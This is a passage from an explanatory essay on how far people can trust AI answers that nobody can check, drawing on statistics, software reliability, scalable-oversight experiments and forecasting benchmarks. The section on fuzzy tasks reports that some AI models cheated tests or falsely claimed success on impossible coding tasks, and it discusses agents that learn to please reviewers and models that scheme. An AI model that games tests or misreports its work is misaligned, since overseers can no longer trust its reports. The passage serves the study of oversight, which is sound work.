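Even that range assumes that checked and unchecked answers of the same kind are right equally often, an assumption Manski calls missing at random. But the company left 200 calculations unchecked for a reason, perhaps because they are much longer than the others. Treating long calculations as a separate kind would make the assumption more plausible, but then that kind would have no checked answers either. If the company keeps sorting questions by whatever makes them hard to check, each kind ends up either entirely checked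 or entirely unchecked. Uncheckable questions lack overlap by definition, and reweighting can hide this only by grouping them with questions that someone could check.

### Why the checked answers tend to be easier

Answers that are hard to check are often hard to get right for the same reason, so the simple rule is more likely to overestimate their accuracy than underestimate it. The rule would do little harm if the two errors were equally likely.

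A system's accuracy on answers people can check may overstate its accuracy on those they can't, partly because the latter are often longer. Suppose the system gets each step of a calculation right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. It will then get 98% of 20-step calculations right but only 61% of 500-step ones, which nobody has time to redo. Real systems sometimes catch their own mistakes, so the drop may be smaller.

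Training may add to the difference, because developers often reward models for right answers to problems that a program can mark automatically. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large software projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agents often wrote code that worked but needed better tests, formatting or general quality before anyone could easily use it. Automatic scoring checks only whether code works, so it may overstate how useful the agents are. Eighteen tasks is a small sample, and agents have improved since, but METR gives a reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, because training with automatic marking should help most on tasks that allow it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a measured time horizon of about one hour on METR's test tasks, yet developers in a separate trial worked more slowly with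 AI, even though many of their tasks also took about an hour. METR suspects that the effect of training is part of the explanation.

Test writers also have to choose or adapt tasks so that they can mark them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR acknowledging that automatic scoring tends to make its tasks less open-ended and less reliant on value judgements. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, acknowledges that its selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds a similar pattern in tests of AI systems that do research. Agents get credible results on machine-learning engineering, where a score on unseen data shows how well they did. There is no comparable test of whether an idea is new or interesting, so researchers use human ratings, language models as judges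 or overlap with earlier literature. Even in data analysis, a correct final number does not show that the choices behind it were sound.

Everyday experience with AI is selective in the same way. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), the first widely adopted systems produced things people can verify in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. The paper's model predicts that what AI systems can do will grow faster than what people have the resources to verify. If the company could check only 100 of its 1,000 answers and 95 were right, the success rate on checked answers would still be 95%, but the possible range for all 1,000 would widen to between 9.5% and 99.5%.

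Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a theoretical reason for a link between verifiability and reliability. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input removes:

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

Here *H(Y)* measures how uncertain the right output is before one sees the input *X*, and *I(X;Y)* measures how much of that uncertainty the input removes. Arithmetic has a ceiling of 1 because the question determines the answer. A medical diagnosis may have a lower ceiling if the patient needs more tests. The company's forecasts likewise have a low ceiling if the drugs' success depends on biology that no one has studied yet. But Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable when its input determines the right output, even if no one can find out what that output is. A mathematical proof thousands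 of pages long therefore also has a ceiling of 1, even if no one can follow it. His theory supports the link between checking and ease when information is missing, but not when the work is beyond human understanding.

Factoring a very large number is a clear exception, because the factors are hard to find but easy to check by multiplication. Some uncheckable questions are also easy to answer. If nine out of ten drug candidates fail, a system that always forecasts failure will be right 90% of the time, and no one has to understand biology to expect that.

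On balance, the company has reason to think that its unchecked answers are right no more often than the checked ones. This lowers the top of its range from 99% to 95% but leaves the bottom at 19%. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) uses a similar assumption in medicine to set limits on both sides. If a drug's benefits and side effects both increase with the dose, a trial of a few doses sets upper and lower limits on the effects at the doses in between. The company has checked answers only to easier questions, so it gets only an upper limit. To set a lower limit, it would need to know how quickly accuracy falls as questions get harder, which researchers try to measure by holding back answers they already have.

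### What perfect checks can show

The calculation so far treats the count of 190 right answers as exact, but checkers make mistakes. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 168 benchmarks and found critical problems in more than 25.7% of the tasks it evaluated, including wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and faulty test environments. If the company's staff had misjudged up to 10 of their 200 answers, between 180 and 200 would be right, and the range would run from 18% to 100%. These errors would add only two points to the 80-point spread that comes from the unchecked answers.

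Checking has limits even if the checkers never make mistakes and can check everything. Suppose a system gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, independently each time. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the fact that it will then answer *n* questions in a row without an error with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* successes and no failures, one looks for the value of *p* at which such a run has only a 5% chance:

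$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all 200 of the company's checked answers had been right, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.5%. To lower it to 0.1%, the staff would need about 3,000 right answers in a row. At a failure rate of 1.5%, a system that answers a million questions a day would give 15,000 wrong answers each day.

Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. Some aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They would also have to check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

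Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how long a program will keep working. For an observer with no prior opinion, the probability that a program which has run without failure for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> will run for a further time *t* is:

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours to expect an even chance of a billion more. An observer can reach high confidence sooner only by starting with a favourable opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours must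 essentially believe that before the test.

Fixing errors as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent errors tend to show up first. In data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider people who trust a product because its makers' methods have always worked. If those methods have succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we start with no opinion about them, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is about 92%, which is encouraging but far below what an aircraft needs. The calculation assumes the next product is similar to the previous ones, which Littlewood and Strigini consider optimistic.

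Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence. They reject the reading, common among readers of the 1993 paper, that this limit is fixed. They add that faster computers have made very long tests more practical, so confidence now depends more on whether the test oracle, the procedure that decides if an output is correct, is trustworthy. No such procedure exists for uncheckable answers, however easy it becomes to run the system.

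Few of the drug company's questions require anything like the reliability of an aircraft. But the 3/*n* bound, like the aircraft calculations, depends on the tests being representative of the cases in which people will use the system. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers could not test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. If all 200 checked answers had been right, the failure rate on questions like those would probably be below 1.5%, but the rate on the forecasts could still be anything.

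### One answer, several success rates

To apply a track record, one also has to decide which track record to use. Suppose one of the company's unchecked answers concerns the right dose of a drug for children. The system based it on a published clinical trial, and an expert would need weeks of reading to check it. This answer belongs to several classes:

| Class of answers | Checked | Right | Success rate |
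|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Answers about published research | 50 | 43 | 86% |
| Answers about published research that cite a clinical trial | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Answers about published research on children | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Answers about published research on children that cite a clinical trial | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Each figure is accurate for its class, but they cannot all be the right level of trust in this answer. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The cases in a narrower class are more like the answer, but fewer of them have been checked. Two right answers are little evidence, and the narrowest class contains only the answer itself, which no one has checked.

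Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty in engineering. A forecast based on earlier products can go wrong because the sample is small, or because the new product differs from the earlier ones in some important way. A larger sample helps only with the first problem. They ask whether, and how closely, software that lands an aircraft automatically resembles software that passes the pilot's commands to its control surfaces. Answering that would take a convincing measure of similarity, and they knew of none.

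When people can eventually check the answers, they can compare ways of grouping them and keep the ones that predict best. The company could do this for its research questions by checking more of them. For questions that no one can check, it could only choose the grouping that predicts best on other questions and assume that it also works for these.

### Deciding with a range

The company doesn't necessarily need to know the exact accuracy of the system, only whether it is high enough to act on. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1 unit, acting on a wrong one loses 4, and ignoring an answer gains and loses nothing. If the answer is right with probability *p*, acting on it pays on average when:

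$$p - 4(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 0.8$$

The range from 19% to 99% includes values on both sides of 80%, so it doesn't tell the company whether to act on the answers. If the company acted on all 1,000, it could gain as much as 950 units or lose as much as 3,050. Two of the earlier assumptions together narrow the range to between 59% and 95%, but that still includes values on both sides of 80%.

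Overall accuracy can also mislead the company about the unchecked answers. If 610 of those 800 were right, overall accuracy would be 80% and the company would break even. But it would gain 150 units on the checked answers and lose 150 on the unchecked ones, so it would do better to ignore the unchecked ones. The company would gain from using them only if more than 640 of the 800 were right, which requires an overall accuracy above 83%.

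The choice of reference class can also reverse the decision. The company should act on the answer about the children's dose if it uses the 86% figure for published research, but not if it uses the 63% figure for research on children.

Manski (2025) discusses several ways to make a decision when the evidence leaves a range of possibilities. One is to assign a personal probability to each possibility and choose the action with the best average result. Someone who considers every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely for the 800 answers would expect half of them to be correct and ignore them. Someone who expects 95% to be correct would act on them all, and no one could tell from the company's records which of the two people was right.

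Another way to decide, known as maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The company would then ignore all 800 answers, since acting on them could lose 3,200 units. It would ignore them even if the possible gain were far larger, as long as acting on them could lose anything.

Manski prefers to minimise the largest possible regret, which is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. If the company ignores the unchecked answers and they are all right, it misses a gain of 1 unit per answer. If it acts on them and they are all wrong, it loses 4 units per answer. Manski's formula for dividing a group between two treatments gives the share of answers to act on:

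$$\delta = \frac{1}{1+4} = 0.2$$

The company would act on 160 of the 800 answers, chosen at random, and ignore the other 640. If all the answers are right, it misses a gain of 640 units, and if all are wrong, it loses 640. No other split has a smaller maximum regret. If the company had a single answer and had to either act on it or ignore it, it would ignore it under the same criterion, because the maximum regret is 1 for ignoring it and 4 for acting on it.

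The 20% depends on the gains and losses as well as on the range, so it is not a level of trust. The company could follow the rule without any belief about how many of the answers are right. Manski adds that dividing a group in this way can help a planner learn, since the results for each part show which treatment works better. The company would likewise learn from any of the 160 answers whose results eventually became known.

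## Experiments in which the researcher holds back the answers

The drug company could not tell whether its track record carried over to the answers nobody could check. A researcher can recreate the company's position by choosing questions that a user cannot answer but someone else can. The researcher hides the answers until the user has decided how much to trust the system, then compares that trust with the results. Researchers in the used-car study also hid the answers, but only to mark people's decisions, whereas those in the experiments below used hidden answers to stand in for answers that nobody has.

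### Sandwiching

The best-known design is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The AI system knows more about the task than the non-experts in the experiment but less than the experts. The non-experts have to get reliable work out of the system without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. At the end, the experts judge how well the non-experts did.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of experiment as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep trying things until they are convinced the system performs well. In the outer loop, experts reveal whether the non-experts were right, and the researchers improve the method. The goal is a method that works the first time, because in real use there would be no outer loop.

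Their own experiment was a simplified version, with published answer keys in place of the experts. Participants chatted with an AI assistant while answering multiple-choice questions, and rated their confidence in each answer. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many of which require specialist knowledge. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of about 5,000 words, with only five minutes per question, so they could not read the whole story.

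| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, alone | 57% | 54% | 6 |
| Exam questions, with the assistant | 75% | 80% | 12 |
| Story questions, alone | 49% | 38% | 17 |
| Story questions, with the assistant | 77% | 75% | 7 |

The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy at five levels of confidence. It gives each level equal weight, however many answers fall into it, unlike the ECE described earlier.

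People were much more accurate on both tasks with the assistant's help, and they did better than the assistant alone. But their calibration improved on the stories and got worse on the exam questions, plausibly because they could partly check what the assistant told them about a story by asking it for a quotation or searching the text for a word it had mentioned. On the exam questions they often had nothing to check against, and some accepted false claims that sounded confident. With four people per task, this is only suggestive.

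Pooling people's answers didn't remove the overconfidence. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers to the exam questions, giving more weight to confident ones, 84 of the combined answers had the maximum confidence of 99%. Only 81% of those were right, which means about 16 were wrong, compared with the one or so expected from a calibrated group.

The experiment was also easier than the situation it imitates. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to believe the assistant. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removes a central difficulty, recognising when a method has become reliable enough to use. They also excluded one of the five people in each of the two groups, because those two did so well without the assistant that they hardly counted as non-experts.

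These results concern outcome-calibrated trust. A researcher who holds back the answers could also run Jacovi and colleagues' three-step test of warranted trust, using the answers to confirm that weakening the assistant had made it perform worse.

### Questions that defeat a web search

Sandwiching needs questions that non-experts can't answer. David Rein and colleagues wrote a benchmark for this purpose, GPQA, whose name includes the words "Google-proof". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled non-experts with full access to the web spent more than 30 minutes on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Experts in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting what they later recognised as mistakes.

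The experts' score is a reminder that answer keys can be wrong. Competent experts disagree with the key more often on harder questions, and either the expert or the key may be wrong.

Many researchers therefore use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection makes the answer key more dependable, but it also removes the questions on which experts slipped or disagreed, which are the most similar to questions that nobody can check. GPT-4 scored 39% on the subset when the benchmark came out, and later models have done much better. Once a system outperforms the experts, they can no longer serve as the more capable group in a sandwiching experiment.

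### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the non-expert with a machine. They expect people to be weak supervisors of future systems that outperform them, so they let a small language model supervise a large one. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, and use it to label new questions. Some of its labels will be wrong.
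2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that scored the same as its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

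Students nearly always outperform their supervisors. The student, a large model, has already learned a great deal before it sees the supervisor's labels, so the labels may only need to show it what the task is. The two models can also know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explores this complementary knowledge as an explanation for how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% and end up at 75%.

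The share of the gap that the students recovered varied greatly. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when they were close in size to their supervisors, but near zero with the smallest supervisors. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. None of their methods worked on every kind of task.

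The supervisor could not have detected any of this. Suppose its labels on a set of yes-or-no questions are 60% right, and the student disagrees with 30% of them. Each time they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The student's accuracy is therefore 60% + 30% = 90% if it is right in every disagreement, and 60% − 30% = 30% if the supervisor is. Counting disagreements can't distinguish these two cases, even when the supervisor's accuracy is known.

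Burns and colleagues also needed correct answers to choose a training method. Large students often improved at first and then began to copy their supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR on the language benchmarks by about 15 percentage points, but the researchers could identify that moment only by looking at the correct answers, which they call cheating. They say they consulted correct answers many times while developing their methods. To guard against methods that worked only on the cases used in development, they set aside GPT-4 and about half the language tasks until later.

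### From easy questions to hard ones

People can often label easy questions correctly even if they can't label hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether a model that learns from easy questions can answer hard ones. They compared a model's score on hard questions after it had seen easy examples, hard examples or none:

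$$\text{Supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

In most tests, easy examples gave 70% to 100% of the benefit of hard ones. This share fell as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, it was 74% when the examples came from eighth-grade tests and 57% when they came from third-grade tests. Easy examples could work better than hard ones when experts made more mistakes in labelling the hard ones.

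A model can recover 100% of the supervision gap and still get many hard questions wrong. For example, if it gets 50% of them right with no examples and 60% with either easy or hard examples, it has recovered the whole gap but still gets 40% wrong. Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell as questions got harder, whichever way they measured difficulty. Their results are encouraging for training models on checkable questions, but they are evidence against the simple rule that uncheckable answers are right as often as checked ones.

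They also acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the test questions before and that the findings may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where no amount of effort reliably produces a correct label.

*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) examines a related step, from tasks that a program can mark with little effort to tasks where marking takes a lot of effort or is subjective. Its method generates many answers and picks the one with the least uncertainty about each next word in its final part. It does not use correct answers. On mathematics, science and coding questions, the method did about as well as methods that pick the most common answer. On engineering designs, which are much harder to check, it improved on a single attempt by 20%.

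They also report gains of up to 26.5% on difficult clinical questions with a different method, which gives the model hints such as the experts' marking criteria. Someone who knew what a good answer looked like had to write those criteria. The selection method needs no correct answers, but Giannone and colleagues still needed a way to score the designs to find out that it worked. Picking the best of several answers also does not show how likely that answer is to be right, so a user would still not know how much to trust it.

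### Fuzzy tasks

The experiments so far mostly use questions with one correct option. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider work that is much harder to mark. They examine a plan to let AI agents do the research that should make later AI systems safe. The plan is meant to end in a calibrated probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Someone then has to decide whether to trust that system before seeing how it behaves in the world.

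They follow Jan Leike, another AI safety researcher, in distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to define exactly what a bus looks like, but almost anyone can tell whether there is one in a photograph.

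Human judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a set of laboratory tests implies about a system's behaviour after release. Developers can't simply train an agent on people's ratings of such work, because the agent would learn to produce what people approve of, and its remaining mistakes would tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

One alternative is to train the agent on a task that is easier to mark and hope the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues call the work they want done the true task and the easier substitute the training proxy. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent might get very good at the proxy by learning what drives those results, but this may not help with the true task if the tests don't measure honesty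 reliably.

The linking assumption is that success on the proxy carries over to the true task. Bowkis and colleagues argue that measuring this directly requires the ability to evaluate the true task, and anyone who could do that would have much less need of a proxy.

A system may not behave the same way as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. Impossible tasks are useful for research on trust because the researcher knows, without solving anything, that any claim of success is false.

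### Two ways out

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to justify trust in a proxy. The first is to understand generalisation well enough to predict how performance on the proxy will carry over.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives an idea of what such a theory could look like. It proves a result for regression, where models predict numbers instead of choosing between options. Under certain assumptions about how the models represent the data, the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the distance between their predictions:

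$$\text{error}(\text{student}) \le \text{error}(\text{supervisor}) - \text{distance}(\text{student}, \text{supervisor})$$

If the supervisor's error is 10 and the distance is 3, the student's error is at most 7. One can calculate the distance without any correct answers, but needs them to find the supervisor's error. In the yes-or-no example, disagreement could mean that the student was much better or much worse than its supervisor. Here the theorem's assumptions rule out the second possibility, so they are the linking assumption, and one cannot tell from the disagreement whether they hold.

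Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extend the theorem to another measure of error. They warn that training the student too hard on the supervisor's labels can make the student worse. They also derive upper and lower bounds on the student's calibration error, and conclude that the supervisor should itself be well calibrated. So even with a theory that covers calibration, someone would still have to establish how well calibrated the supervisor is on the hard questions.

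The second option is to get better at evaluating the true task. People might split it into parts that they can judge, or have two AI systems debate the answer before a human judge, as a later section describes. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are enough, because some parts will still be fuzzy and the evidence from different parts may share errors.

### What a hidden answer can prove

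To study either approach, researchers need fuzzy tasks whose correct results they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two stand-ins. One is a task that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert can't, as in sandwiching. The other is research finished after the model's training cutoff, so that the result can't be in the training data.

Finished research comes closer to the real problem because nobody knew the answer when the work began. But research that ended in a clear result is not a random sample of all research, and it leaves out the questions nobody could answer. An older model can be tested on more finished research, but it is weaker than the systems people want to know about.

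Both stand-ins are more useful for rejecting a method than for confirming it. If people using a method become overconfident on questions that an expert could easily settle, there is little reason to expect them to do better when no expert can. A good result is harder to interpret, since people may have calibrated their trust well partly because the questions were answerable. In Manski's terms, the questions that no one can answer have no overlap with those in the experiment, however carefully the researcher hides the answers.

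### The argument from a widening gap

The best reply is that a researcher can widen the gap gradually, testing a method with a supervisor slightly weaker than the system, then with progressively weaker ones. If the method keeps working as the gap widens, that is some reason to expect it to work at the next gap, even if nobody can check the answers there. Anyone who dismissed this evidence would have to explain why the method should fail just when experts can no longer check the answers.

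How much this is worth depends on the method's track record. After four successes, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for methods that have never failed would put the probability of a fifth at 83%. But the formula assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, and the next gap is larger by design.

The results so far are mixed. On the language benchmarks in Burns and colleagues' study, PGR rose with student size, and the confidence method helped most when the gap was large. On chess puzzles, PGR fell as the student grew. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR fell steadily as the gap widened, and Hase and colleagues saw a decline when they moved from eighth-grade to third-grade examples.

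People can trust a method the right amount even if it becomes less accurate as the gap widens, provided that they can predict how much its accuracy will fall. In a stricter test, researchers would write down the accuracy they expect at each new gap before looking at the hidden answers. If their forecasts kept coming true, they would have evidence for their way of extrapolating as well as for the method.

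The pattern could still break, because it isn't obvious what counts as the next gap in difficulty. Hase and colleagues used seven measures of difficulty, including school grade, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the question, and found that they correlated only weakly with each other. A method could have an excellent record as questions get harder by one measure and still fail when they get harder in another way.

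Second, systems that outperform everyone may differ in kind from those in the experiments. Burns and colleagues point out that today's models have read a great deal of human work, so they may have seen tasks similar to the test questions. Knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out. Future models may also be better at predicting what their human supervisors will think, which would make it easier to copy human mistakes. Both differences could make the present results too optimistic. Burns and colleagues partly address the first with an experiment in which an older image classifier supervised a stronger vision model whose earlier training included no labelled images. The stronger model still did much better than its supervisor.

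Researchers could also keep each gap small by having each system help supervise a slightly stronger one. Burns and colleagues tried this with models of increasing size. It worked well on chess puzzles, but helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all in predicting which replies people prefer. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan with the same structure, in which each generation of agents provides evidence that the next is safe. Suppose each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, provided all the earlier ones were. The chance that ten in a row are right is then 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Anyone who trusts the tenth system at 95% because its own assessment looks as good as the first is ignoring the chance that one of the earlier nine was wrong.

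## Waiting for outcomes that settle the question later

In those experiments, someone already had the correct answers and hid them. Nobody has the answer to a forecast yet, but in many cases anyone can check it once the date has passed. This suggests defining trust in answers about the future as calibrated if it matches what later turns out to be true. The evidence is a record of earlier forecasts with known outcomes. The linking assumption is that pending forecasts will match events as well as those in the record did.

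Forecasting systems usually answer with a probability, such as a 70% chance that a drug will pass its trial. Trusting that answer means adopting 70% as one's own probability. If the drug fails, the forecast may still have been a good one, because drugs with a 70% chance fail 30% of the time. Only a long series of such forecasts can show whether 70% was the right figure. If the outcomes are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 20 drugs a 70% chance could easily see anywhere from 50% to 90% of them pass. With 1,000 drugs, the share would probably lie between 67% and 73%.

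### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. Under the Brier score, the penalty is (*p* − *z*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *z* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*. The expected penalty is:

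$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the term before it is zero only when *p* = *q*. Honesty therefore gives the lowest expected penalty, and statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Not every reasonable-looking rule is proper. Here is what a forecaster who believes 70% can expect from the Brier score and from a rule that takes the plain distance between *p* and *z*:

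| Stated probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty by plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | **0.30** |

Under the plain-distance rule, a forecaster scores best by claiming certainty, so training a forecasting model with that rule would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

A proper scoring rule rewards people for stating what they believe, whether or not they have good reasons to believe it. Someone who wrongly thinks the chance is 70% still expects to score best by saying 70%, and discovers the mistake only when the outcomes are known.

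### Calibrated but uninformative

The drug company from earlier had 300 forecasts of whether a drug would work. Suppose that years later all 300 outcomes are known, and 30 of the drugs worked. We can split the Brier score into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_p \frac{n_p}{N}\,(p-\rho_p)^2 \;+\; \sum_p \frac{n_p}{N}\,\rho_p(1-\rho_p)$$

$n_p$ is the number of forecasts with probability *p*, and $\rho_p$ is the share of those events that happened. The first part measures miscalibration. The second part, called refinement, shrinks as the forecaster gets better at separating events that happen from events that don't.

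Three forecasters might have assessed the 300 drugs, with two of them picking the same 60 as promising. Of those 60 drugs, 24 worked, compared with only 6 of the other 240.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% for every drug | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| Informed | 40% for the 60, 2.5% for the rest | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.0675 |
| Overconfident | 70% for the 60, 0% for the rest | 0.0185 | 0.0675 | 0.0860 |

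Like the model that said "68%" to every question, the base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the company choose which drugs to develop. The overconfident forecaster is miscalibrated but gets a slightly better Brier score. Once it knows the outcomes, the company could correct the overconfident forecasts by reading 70% as 40% and 0% as 2.5%, which would make them as good as the informed ones. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that a similar correction lowered AI forecasters' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

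### A perfect record without any knowledge

The base-rate forecaster had to know that one drug in ten works. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even the base rate.

They describe forecasting as a game against Nature, who picks the sequence of events. If the forecaster follows a fixed method without randomness, Nature can win, for example by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. It then always rains after a forecast of 30% and never after one of 60%, so every forecast is at least 50 percentage points from the observed frequency.

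The result changes if the forecaster may randomise. Foster and Vohra show that the forecaster can then bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

In a simple version, the forecaster uses only the levels 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keeps a record for each. If a level has matched the frequency of rain on the days it was used, or has never been used, the forecaster picks it. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring levels where the lower has been too low and the higher too high, because 0% can't be too high and 100% can't be too low. Suppose it has rained on 55% of the days with a 40% forecast and 35% of the days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster picks one of these two levels at random. Rain would make the record for 40% worse but the record for 50% better, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right odds, the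 expected harm and benefit roughly cancel, whatever the weather. The accumulated errors therefore grow more slowly than the number of days, and the gaps between the forecasts and the frequency of rain shrink to about the distance between levels.

The result holds only if each outcome is settled without knowledge of the random draw and the forecaster learns past outcomes, and it guarantees calibration only in the long run. The guarantee covers only the miscalibration part of the Brier score, so an evaluator can expose an ignorant forecaster by comparing its full Brier score with that of an informed rival on the same questions. No one suspects AI systems of using this trick, but it shows that good calibration alone is weak evidence that a forecaster understands anything. The trick would not work on questions that never get outcomes, because it depends on seeing them.

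### AI forecasters in 2026

AI forecasters now have substantial records. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally good at prediction. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several systems from superforecasters by accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

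A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, which is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't establish it. The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different questions since. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

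Good Judgment makes the same objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent adds that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, reports that the human score rests on 57 market questions and 521 data questions. The two groups carry equal weight, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a data question.

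Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which people and bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score of a team of the ten best bots against ten professional forecasters, where zero means a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

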